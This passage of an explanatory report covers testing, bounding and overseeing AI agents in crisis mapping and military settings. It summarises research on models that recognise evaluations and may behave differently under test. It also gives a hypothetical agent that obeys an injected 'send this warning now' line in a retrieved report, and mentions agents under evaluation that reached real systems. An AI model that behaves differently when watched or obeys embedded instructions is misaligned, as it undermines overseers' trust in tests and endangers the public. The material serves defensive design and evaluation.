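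### Breaking the assembled system on purpose

A replay in which every connection works shows only how a system performs under good conditions, so testers also have to introduce faults. They have to test the complete system this way, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, though using either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. They note that this was a deliberate attack on paired models, not a test of a command system.

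To seed a fault, testers record a run that went well, alter one message between two agents in a known way and let the run continue from there. Richard and colleagues suggest taking faults from a published list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, or reusing failures from earlier trials. For example, testers of a flood system might send the routing agent yesterday's flood outline instead of today's. Similar mistakes also happen without seeding, and made up 38.5% of the errors in the disaster benchmark DORA.

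The testers then record who or what catches the fault, how long that takes and whether the proposed route changes. They also need clean runs for comparison, since routes vary even without the fault. If the system proposes a flooded road in 1 of 20 clean runs and in 12 of 20 runs with the old outline, the old outline is affecting the routes. A program that checks messages at each handoff would stop an outline with missing coordinates, but yesterday's outline is correct in form, so the program would have to compare the outline's date with the time of the request.

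False reports become more convincing as agents repeat them. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an opinion piece on AI in military exercises, describes a hypothetical case in which one assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing and a third retrieves the briefing as background. An officer would then see three consistent accounts that all come from one invented event.

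In a civil version of this test, testers would plant a false call about a collapsed bridge and let it reach the agent through the call log, a shift summary and a digest of social media. The agent should report these as one source. The testers can then add a traffic camera that shows cars crossing the bridge. A good output would present the conflict and ask someone to check the bridge. This is demanding, since conflicting evidence was the hardest case for the models in Liu and colleagues' abstention test.

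Testers should simulate two kinds of communications loss. The easier kind for an agent to detect is a connection that fails outright, because the agent receives an error message. The harder kind is a data feed that still looks normal, such as a river gauge that keeps repeating its 04:00 reading. Testers should also cut the link to the model itself to find out whether the staff can carry on without it. The same runs should include deadlines, because GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively in those of Payne's games that had them.

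Faults can also combine. Five faults that may each be present or absent give 32 combinations, but six well-chosen runs are enough to test every pair of faults with both present, with each present without the other, and with neither present. This shortcut assumes that failures come from a few factors acting together, and Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed this for agents.

### Exercises with real staff

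Testers often save time by having a language model play the person who uses the agent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that compared such stand-ins with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The stand-ins made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were also more polite than real people and asked more questions, so testing an agent with them is different from testing it with a duty officer who types three words at the end of a night shift.

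An exercise should therefore involve the people who will work with the agent, on their usual shifts and with at least one handover. Wolfe's Arctic game offers a usable format, although its AI played the opponent rather than an adviser. The organisers deliberately gave all players incomplete information and recorded every output for later analysis. The AI also invented a legal justification for the Russian platform, and the participants had to debate how to challenge a claim with no legal basis.

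An exercise for an advisory agent could use such an opponent to supply the deception. But participants found that the opponent kept up the pressure almost regardless of what NATO did, so people should play the adversary in some runs.

### The next crisis may not be in the archive

Replays depend on past crises, which are a small sample. DORA's 45 disasters cover ten types of hazard, an average of fewer than five per type. If one flood in 50 involves a dam failure, an archive of 45 floods has a 40% chance of containing none.

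The sample may also contain too many easy cases. DORA's top-ranked agent scored 59% on tasks that needed only optical images but 17% on tasks that combined multispectral images with elevation and slope data. A service that tests its agent on an archive of mostly clear days and simple requests would overestimate the agent's ability.

Testers can build new cases by combining parts of past crises, such as the cloud cover of one flood, the road network of another and the telephone outage of a third. These cases can expose a weakness in an agent before a real crisis does. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how often such combinations will occur, and testers will only build the ones they think of. For a confrontation between nuclear powers, there are few past cases to draw on. An agent's approval should therefore list the conditions it was tested under.

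### Models that recognise a test

Even with a perfect archive, an agent might behave differently in a replay than in a real crisis because it recognises the test. A replay contains many clues, such as old dates, unusually tidy folders and colleagues who never write back.

Current models are fairly good at using such clues. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real session 89% of the time. The weakest model scored 76%, and guessing would score 50%. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

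Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The real sessions were mostly chats and coding work, so the results may differ for emergencies. The study also did not measure whether models act on what they recognise.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning about being tested changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing such reasoning. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

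*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 35 open models and found that explicitly telling them they were being tested helped weak models and hurt strong ones trained to follow instructions. A service therefore can't correct for test recognition by taking the same few points off every score. The paper also found that the models' apparent ability to detect tests was mostly sensitivity to the format of benchmarks. This is encouraging for replay, because a replayed emergency doesn't need to look like a benchmark.

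*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an external evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgment of whether a model behaves as intended, for one developer's model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The paper also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An emergency service that rents a closed model could not do this itself because it has no access to the model's internals.

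A service can still make its tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models showed signs of recognising a test at a rate much closer to the rate in real traffic than traditional evaluations produce. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures realism by re-creating 50 real coding sessions from their opening requests and comparing each copy with its original, in both orders. A mapping service could compare replayed sessions with live ones in the same way, and aim for copies that a judge can tell from the originals no more than half the time.

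It could also test for the effect directly by running the same flood with and without obvious signs of a test. If the agent declines to map a clouded town in 18 of 20 marked runs but only 9 of 20 unmarked ones, its good record on abstention depends on those signs. Equal results would be reassuring, though the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

### Keeping the test contained

A realistic test can be mistaken for a real crisis. On 9 November 1979, a recorded scenario of a missile attack went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and US air-defence aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review, relying on a US diplomatic account from the time, reports that built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

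AI agents can affect the real world more directly during an exercise, because they can act through any tool or account they can reach. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems. Writing "exercise only" in a prompt doesn't prevent this, so the systems that receive an agent's requests have to enforce the boundary between the exercise and the real world.

Eurasia Review proposes an exercise label that stays attached to a fictional event through every summary, export and exchange between national systems. Operational software should not upgrade a generated report of unknown origin to verified intelligence. Agents in training would also use expiring credentials. Each permission would specify the effects it allows, the authority responsible and when it ends, and moving from exercise to operations would require a separate decision.

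These protections need testing too. Exercise directors could remove the label from a report, replay an outdated briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected service. They would then record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether a task continued after the agent that started it stopped, and how quickly people regained control.

A test can carry a permanent label without the label alerting the model, if the label travels in a field that the surrounding software reads but never passes to the model. The software can then attach the label to everything the agent produces during the exercise, without relying on the agent to copy it. Staff who receive the output still see the label, so they know it comes from a test.

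Some planners may object that such controls make exercises slow and artificial. In response, Eurasia Review proposes keeping the scenario as hard as possible and restricting only what its outputs can authorise outside the exercise. Real ships and aircraft can still take part under approved rules.

However, an alliance's opponents cannot see labels inside its computers. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack, but did not establish how far that fear extended.

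## How can an agent's autonomy be bounded?

Exercise labels and expiring credentials limit the effects an agent can have during a test. A deployed agent needs limits too, because its test results are evidence only about the tasks and conditions tested.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes two things that designers can limit. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent works without its user's involvement. Agency is its capacity to carry out an intention, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but little agency. If it had many tools but kept asking for feedback, it would have more agency and less autonomy.

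Some researchers argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Some scales tie the two together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as models become more capable. The difference matters when a better model comes out. If autonomy is a design choice, an emergency service can install the new model without giving the agent more freedom until evidence supports it.

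### Five levels, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role. Angelidis and colleagues adapt these levels to crisis mapping and specify the evidence an agent would need for each.

| User's role | What the user controls | Crisis-mapping task | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work; the agent helps on request | Find satellite images and answer look-ups | The agent reports when no suitable image exists |
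| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Draft a flood outline for an analyst to edit | Accurate outlines, each with a map of its uncertainty |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Run an analysis of many steps with checkpoints | pass^k on replayed emergencies, and useful abstention |
| 4. Approver | Approves consequential actions and clears obstacles | Produce a map ready for release | Agreement with analysts in shadow mode, and high evidence validity |
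| 5. Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | Screen images for cloud | Few rejections in supervised use, then monitoring for drift |

Angelidis and colleagues judge that current evidence supports only the two lowest levels, and those only partly. Agents often pick the right tools but make many mistakes when retrieving data, a level 1 task. In one study of map agents, 54 of 68 failures came from faulty map-service data or mismatched search results, and none came from planning. Level 3 is supported only for short tasks. On the benchmark GeoLLM-Engine, success fell from 100% with one tool to between 32% and 70% with ten, depending on the prompt. Level 4 would require shadow-mode results that are still missing, and level 5 suits only low-consequence tasks.

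This judgement is based largely on a lack of tests, so it doesn't prove that agents would fail at level 3 or 4. A mapping service with good replay results of its own could argue for level 3.

Autonomy levels should be assigned to individual tasks rather than to the agent as a whole. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. That makes sense when comparing two ways of doing the same task, but screening images for cloud at level 5 may be less dangerous than drafting an evacuation map at level 2. A supplier's promise that people will keep the authority to decide could describe any of the first four levels, so a buyer needs to ask which one the supplier means. The level names can also mislead, because "consultant" refers to the user in Feng and colleagues' scale but to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scale.

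Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by running it without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. Suppose a routing agent needs 95%. It reaches 80% alone, 88% when a person approves or rejects its actions, and 96% when a person also gives feedback at checkpoints, so it would be a level 3 agent. But the method would also class an agent that reaches 95% alone as level 5, so capability would still determine the level. An emergency service should treat the result as the least human involvement the agent needs, and require more where an error could kill someone.

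### Writing a mission envelope

Two agents at the same level may differ in the floods they can handle and the data they can use. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend trusting an agent only for a delimited role and context, which they call a mission envelope. The envelope declares the role, conditions, data sources and actions for which testers have evidence and a fielding authority has given approval. With invented details, a county might write this one:

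| Element | The county's limits |
|---|---|
| Role | Propose evacuation routes and draft public messages for the duty officer |
| Conditions | River floods in four named valleys, with water below 6 metres and no dam failure |
| Data sources | Twelve named gauges with readings under 30 minutes old, the road authority's closure list, and images from the mapping service |
| Tools | Read-only queries, a route calculator, a private drafts folder, and a request form for new satellite images |
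| Actions | May query, calculate and draft; may order an image with approval; may not task a unit or issue a public warning |
| Duration | One 12-hour shift, with at most 600 gauge queries |
| Outside the envelope | Stop proposing routes, name the condition that failed, and pass the collected data to the duty officer |

The limits on an agent's autonomy should come from its tests. If the highest water in the replayed floods was 6 metres, the county has no evidence of how the agent performs at 7. A person or software must also be able to notice when a condition is no longer met. Software can check a gauge reading's age or a valley's name, but the duty officer may be the first to hear that a dam has failed. The county shouldn't rely on the agent alone to notice, because models in Liu and colleagues' tests often carried on when they should have declined.

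The last row makes stopping an acceptable result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, likewise counts a qualified abstention or a referral as a valid outcome. It also lets designers keep the limits in a separately versioned file when the limits change faster than the rest of the specification. The county could then cut the maximum age of a gauge reading from 30 minutes to 15 without rewriting the rest, and the log would show which limits applied on a given night.

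Agents can exceed a resource limit by delegating work. If the county limits its agent to 600 queries to a gauge network, and that agent delegates to three others that each inherit the full allowance, the three could together send 1,800. *Agent Contracts* (2026) prevents this with a conservation rule, which requires that the delegated agents' combined budgets not exceed the delegating agent's budget.

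### What carmakers can specify and crisis teams cannot

Developers of automated cars can't test every journey either, so they declare an operational design domain, which sets out the weather, road types, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system should work. Testers then draw scenarios from that domain and report how much of it they covered. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this approach to command and control, where nobody can list every situation but testers could still sample from a declared domain.

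A civil service can use much of the method. If the county distinguishes three types of terrain, three water levels, two types of satellite image, and working or broken telephone lines, it has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. A fielding authority can examine the claim that the service tested 32 of them, and the four untested combinations can stay outside the envelope.

A list of declared conditions is much less useful against an adversary, who, unlike the weather, can exploit an agent's limits. An enemy who knows that an agent stops when its sources conflict can plant a conflict to stop it, or could feed it false reports that meet every declared condition. Testers would have to add deception to the list, but they can't enumerate its forms as they can types of road.

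Even without an enemy, a crisis can change in kind partway through. When a flood reaches a chemical plant, for example, a routing problem becomes a problem of predicting where fumes will drift. A self-driving car that leaves its operating domain can often pull over, but an evacuation has to continue after the agent stops, so the agent's operating envelope is safe only if staff can take over. Richard and colleagues suggest that future work adapt software from regulated civilian industries that derives operational and adversarial test scenarios from a declared envelope. That would help testers examine the conditions they have stated, but they would still have to anticipate events such as the flood reaching the plant.

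### From written limits to enforced ones

As in exercises, a prompt instruction is too weak to limit what an agent does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, cites experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira in which safe behaviour in text did not carry over to tool calls. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools give it, even if no commander granted that authority. The county should therefore set permissions by class of action and enforce them outside the model.

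| Class of action | Example | Permission | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Query a river gauge | Free, up to the query limit | Read-only credentials and a counter |
| Draft | Write a route or a warning | Free | A folder that no publishing system can read |
| Use shared capacity | Order a satellite image | The duty officer approves each order | A gateway holds the order until she does |
| Commit crews or inform the public | Task a boat crew, issue a warning | None | The agent has no credentials for those systems |

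Suppose the river rises quickly at 02:10. The agent reads the gauges and the closure list, calculates a route and drafts a warning for three villages. One report it retrieves contains the words "send this warning now". The agent treats them as an instruction and tries to send the warning, but fails because it has no credentials for the warning system. The gateway logs the attempt and alerts the duty officer, who corrects a street name in the draft and issues the warning from her own account.

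Enforcement has to account for the effects of an agent's actions as well as the names of the tools it uses. If the drafts folder copies its contents to the county website every 15 minutes, an agent with permission to save drafts there can also publish them. Testers should trace where each permitted output goes before they classify the action as harmless.

When an action is only sometimes acceptable, a checker can review it before the agent executes it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing the rules such a checker applies. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action or have a language model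 re-examine the plan.

The rules prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of cases with programming agents and stopped all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks, adding milliseconds of delay. Those tests used known types of hazard, so they show that a rule can work once somebody has identified the danger. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, nearly 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A county could use a model to suggest rules, but people would have to look for the ones it missed.

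Each irreversible step needs an approval that covers that exact action. If the agent changes the area of a satellite order after the duty officer has approved it, the gateway should require a new approval from her. The county should decide beforehand which actions count as irreversible, because Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential. Under time pressure, an officer who receives dozens of these requests may not examine each one properly.

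A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for a human approver. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If each copy fails on 10% of missions, independent failures would coincide on 1%, but at the measured overlap they coincide on about 9.5%. The missions were not emergencies and the agents were not approving each other's work, so the figure doesn't give a miss rate for an AI approver. It does show that a service can't multiply two failure rates and treat the product as its risk. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another vendor brought no further significant reduction.

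### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Some requirements, such as giving the time of every gauge reading in a draft, are too frequent or too minor to justify stopping the agent each time. Bhardwaj's behavioural contracts cover these as well as absolute prohibitions. A contract has four parts: preconditions that must hold at the start, invariants that must hold throughout, governance policies on matters such as tool use and spending, and recovery steps for minor breaches. It divides the invariants and policies into hard constraints, where one violation breaks the contract, and soft constraints, which the agent may violate briefly.

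Because a language model doesn't behave identically each time, the contract states probabilities. Let H(t) and S(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent satisfies at step t. An agent meets the contract if, in sessions that start with the preconditions satisfied:

P(H(t) = 1 at every step) ≥ p

P(whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

Here p is the required probability, δ is the tolerated shortfall, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the agent must normally satisfy at least eight. If it drops to seven, it has three steps to get back to eight.

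An agent that only just meets a contract with p = 95% has a 5% chance of breaking a hard constraint in each session. If the county runs three sessions a day through a ten-day flood and the sessions are independent, the chance of getting through all 30 without a violation is 0.95^30, or about 21%. That might be tolerable for a formatting rule but not for one against false warnings, so the county should also withhold the credentials. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes its deterministic enforcement, applied where the software executes an action, from statistical guarantees like these.

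Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, and recovery from soft violations succeeded 17% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Agents with contracts detected five to seven soft violations per session that agents without them missed, though an agent without a contract has nothing to check its behaviour against. Bhardwaj designed both the method and the benchmark, and the benchmark has no established link to crisis work. The wide range in recovery is the more useful result for a buyer, because a contract that works with one model may fail with another.

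Formal proof can add confidence about narrow properties of a system. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers verify a policy before deployment and software then checks each proposed action against it. Engineers can prove, for example, that no permitted sequence of calls reaches the dispatch system, but not that the agent will "keep residents safe", because that goal is too vague to check.

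### Stopping without leaving a mess

A county may need to stop an agent that has left its envelope, broken a hard constraint or lost the duty officer's confidence. *Agent Contracts* points out that halting a model mid-run would require support from its provider. A county that rents its model can still have its own gateway refuse every further tool call, including calls from agents to which the first one delegated work. The model may keep producing text on the provider's computers, but it can no longer change anything in the county's systems.

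When an agent is stopped, the duty officer needs to know what it had finished. A useful handover lists the latest readings with their times, the unfinished tasks and any drafts that nobody has checked. Handover is fairly easy for an agent that only reads and drafts. An agent that moves ambulances is harder to stop, because it may already have sent two crews out of one district without calling in their replacements. Before allowing an agent to take such actions, a service should decide whether a stop means completing, reversing or freezing each one, and practise the handover.

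### What a rule checker misses

A checker can confirm that an action is of a permitted type without confirming that it makes sense. For example, a rule that lets an agent propose reassigning units would allow both moves in the earlier military scenario, including the one that exposes the main force.

Harm can also build up across permitted actions. Suppose the county's agent drafts three evacuation plans, each sending 150 villagers to a school with room for 200. Each plan satisfies a rule that no single plan may exceed the shelter's capacity, but together they send 450 people there. The evaluator in Bhardwaj's framework assesses each turn independently of earlier ones, so it would miss this unless the county supplied a running total. Wang and colleagues' checker considers the whole trajectory up to the proposed action, so it could enforce a limit on the total if someone wrote that rule.

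Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent harm from bad advice, because a person takes the harmful action. If the agent recommends a flooded road and the duty officer sends a convoy down it, the permissions have worked as designed. The agent that ranked the gas report too low caused harm in the same way, without assigning anyone a task.

The county can reduce this risk by treating the display of a recommendation as an action with its own preconditions. The software might display a route only if the agent has read the closure list within the past ten minutes, attached the time of each bridge report, and provided at least one alternative route. These rules would block a route based on old data, but they would not prevent the agent from choosing poorly between two routes with current data or failing to consult a relevant source. A low level of autonomy therefore limits an agent's direct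 actions far more than its influence on decisions.

### Widening the limits in the field

US Army Cyber Command is adjusting such limits while its agents work, and it still keeps a human in the loop. MeriTalk reports that the effort began in April 2026 under Task Force Lexington with a few roles, including data engineers and exploitation analysts, and has since grown to map a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that staff watch the agents daily and weekly, retrain them when needed and decide which tasks the agents could do alone.

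This resembles the ladder, because an agent's autonomy on each task depends on its observed performance. But in MeriTalk's account, Eubank gave no threshold for moving a task from human review to independent work. He also said that each machine team checks in with its human team every day. A daily review can catch an error in an analyst's report before anyone uses it, but it comes too late to stop an agent from making a bad change to a live network. "Human in the loop" could mean either a check before each action or a review afterwards, so outsiders can't tell how tightly the command bounds its agents. An agent's earlier record also may not predict how it behaves after retraining.

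The Army's next step, Project Griffin, makes the limits more important because it seeks agents that respond to intruders as well as detect them. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described an autonomous response "within prescribed parameters of a human operator". Those parameters would be the mission envelope. Whether they work will depend on details such as which machines an agent may disconnect, for how long, and who can reconnect them.

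The War on the Rocks commentary, which proposes that agents qualify on real missions, bases its argument on mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates an intent and letting them decide how to carry it out. A unit may lose contact with headquarters, so its agents must be able to act without asking, and a commander learns whether to trust them by watching them operate when cut off. The commander would be responsible for the risk and would bound it with guardrails, tool limits and kill switches. The commentary also recommends that units run models on their own hardware, because an enemy, a contract dispute or a policy change could cut off access to a vendor's model.

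The argument for local control is sound, though limited. A unit that runs its own model can freeze the version it tested and halt a run without a vendor's help. The case for qualifying agents on real missions is weaker. It draws on a hobby project at home, in which dozens of agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware and a mistake only wastes money. A bad targeting recommendation can kill people before the commander has learned anything about the agent. Running the agent in shadow mode, or allowing it only to read and draft, would let a commander observe it on real missions with far less risk.

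Making an agent stop whenever it loses contact lets an enemy disable it by cutting the link, but giving it more freedom at that point also gives the enemy a reason to cut the link. A unit could instead define a narrower set of permitted actions than usual for periods without contact, limited to reversible ones that testers have already tried with the link down. A surveillance agent might keep updating its local picture and storing proposals, but leave the officer on the spot to assign any new tasks to crews.

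## When does human control work under time pressure?

An officer who keeps the final decision can stop a bad proposal only if she recognises it before the decision is due. Suppose that at 02:10 the county's agent proposes evacuating a village over the mill bridge. To judge the proposal, the duty officer needs:

- **An accurate picture** of the flood and of the agent, including the mistakes the agent tends to make.
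- **Independent information**, such as a call to a crew near the bridge. If the agent's road database is out of date, she won't find the error by reading the same database.
- **Authority to refuse**, so that she can hold a proposal back without first winning an argument with her superiors.
- **Time** to make the call and think about the answer.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted their ship's combat system too little. It had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output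 and shot the aircraft down (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

### What an approval rate hides

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Calibrated reliance requires avoiding both, and an approval rate measures neither.

Suppose an agent makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right. A reviewer accepts 171 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. She has caught only 4 of the 20 errors, yet her approval rate of 93.5% (187 out of 200) looks reasonable for an agent that is right 90% of the time. A second reviewer could have the same approval rate and catch far more errors. The last row of the table assumes that every caught error leads to a right decision and every refusal of good advice leads to a wrong one.

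| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 171 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Approval rate | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice accepted) | 80% | 35% |
| Under-reliance (share of right advice refused) | 5% | 0% |
| Right decisions | 175 | 193 |

The agent alone would have made 180 right decisions, so the first reviewer made the result worse. The general formula is:

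change in right decisions = (errors caught × share put right) − (good advice refused × share that ends in an error)

Her result is 4 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −5. The assumption about refusals is harsh, since an officer who refuses a good route may choose another good one. She improves on the agent if fewer than 4 of her 9 refusals end in an error.

The consequences of her decisions matter as well as the counts, as they do in tests of the agent alone. If the 4 errors she caught would have sent convoys into floodwater and her 9 refusals each caused a ten-minute delay, most services would want to keep her.

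### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, a general tendency to rely on the machine, from automation bias, which is adopting its advice without an independent check. They explained both by how people divide their attention, and found that people skip checks most when their mental load is high. A duty officer with three telephones ringing will attend to whatever seems to need her, so she is less likely to check an agent that has been right all week.

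Reliable systems can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the agent's accuracy from 90% to 99% would remove most of its errors, but the officer might catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Automation can also reduce people's situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that automated more or less of a task. It used a rank correlation that would be 1 if results always improved with more automation and −1 if they always got worse. With more automation, performance improved while the system worked (0.51), but situation awareness fell (−0.29), and performance was worse when the automation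 failed and people had to take over (−0.34).

The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Agentic decision support selects an action when it proposes what to do. An officer may therefore be better prepared for an agent's failure if the agent draws the flood map but leaves her to plan the route.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Their argument is a good reason to test an agent in the operations centre that will use it, but it doesn't make the warning less relevant.

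Time also limits how many agents one person can supervise. If a proper check takes four minutes, an officer can check at most 15 proposals an hour. Three agents that each send six an hour give her 18, so at least three must wait or go through unchecked. Two agents would give her 12, which she has time to check, but if five arrive together, the last must wait at least 16 minutes.

Armed forces value agents partly because agents reduce the number of staff needed. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Cutting staff this much also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

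### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI advice in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

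People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But changing an answer can be the right decision, so these rates are a better measure of how readily people follow AI advice than of how often they follow bad advice.

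In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials and the public in 9.0%, but those trials include ones where the advice was right. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice gives a better idea of the risk. Its predicted rates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

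Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that training had not reduced under-reliance. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they counted 516 trials, and the cadets should have completed only about 524 easy trials with AI advice in total (236 × 5 × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet was right the first time and had nothing to change.

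The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, which it would be in a service whose test claims are reliable. But in the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. A badly run test is therefore worse than no test, because approval can make people rely more on an agent whether or not it is reliable.

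The comparison can't isolate the effect of West Point's training. The academy selects its students, and the public answered three years earlier. The cadets also did much better than the public in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), although the regression adjusts for practice scores. Cadets are not commanders, and one aircraft silhouette is much easier to check than an agent's plan.

### When experts receive wrong advice

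*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
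| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The product was simulated and had a high error rate, so the figures don't predict results in a clinic. But they show that a short run of good advice can lead experts to accept judgments they would otherwise have rejected.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice, with a time limit on half the images. The advice improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led experts to abandon a correct judgment. The time limit made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the advice, but it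 didn't make such reversals more frequent.

One measure of that movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight an officer gives to an agent's advice is the distance she moves towards its estimate, divided by the gap between its estimate and her first one. If she first estimates that 400 people need evacuating, the agent estimates 800 and she settles on 600, the weight is 200/400, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the agent, and 1 means she adopted its number. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. An emergency service could compare the weights its staff give to right and wrong advice. Similar weights would mean that staff can't tell right advice from wrong.

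Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A service therefore can't apply a standard correction for urgency and has to test at the pace at which it works.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians took part, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors planted in them scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions. The training therefore didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant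 had it.

Physicians can also gain little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 physicians, access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did better than the physicians. Requiring a human to make the decision therefore doesn't guarantee that it combines the strengths of the human and the model.

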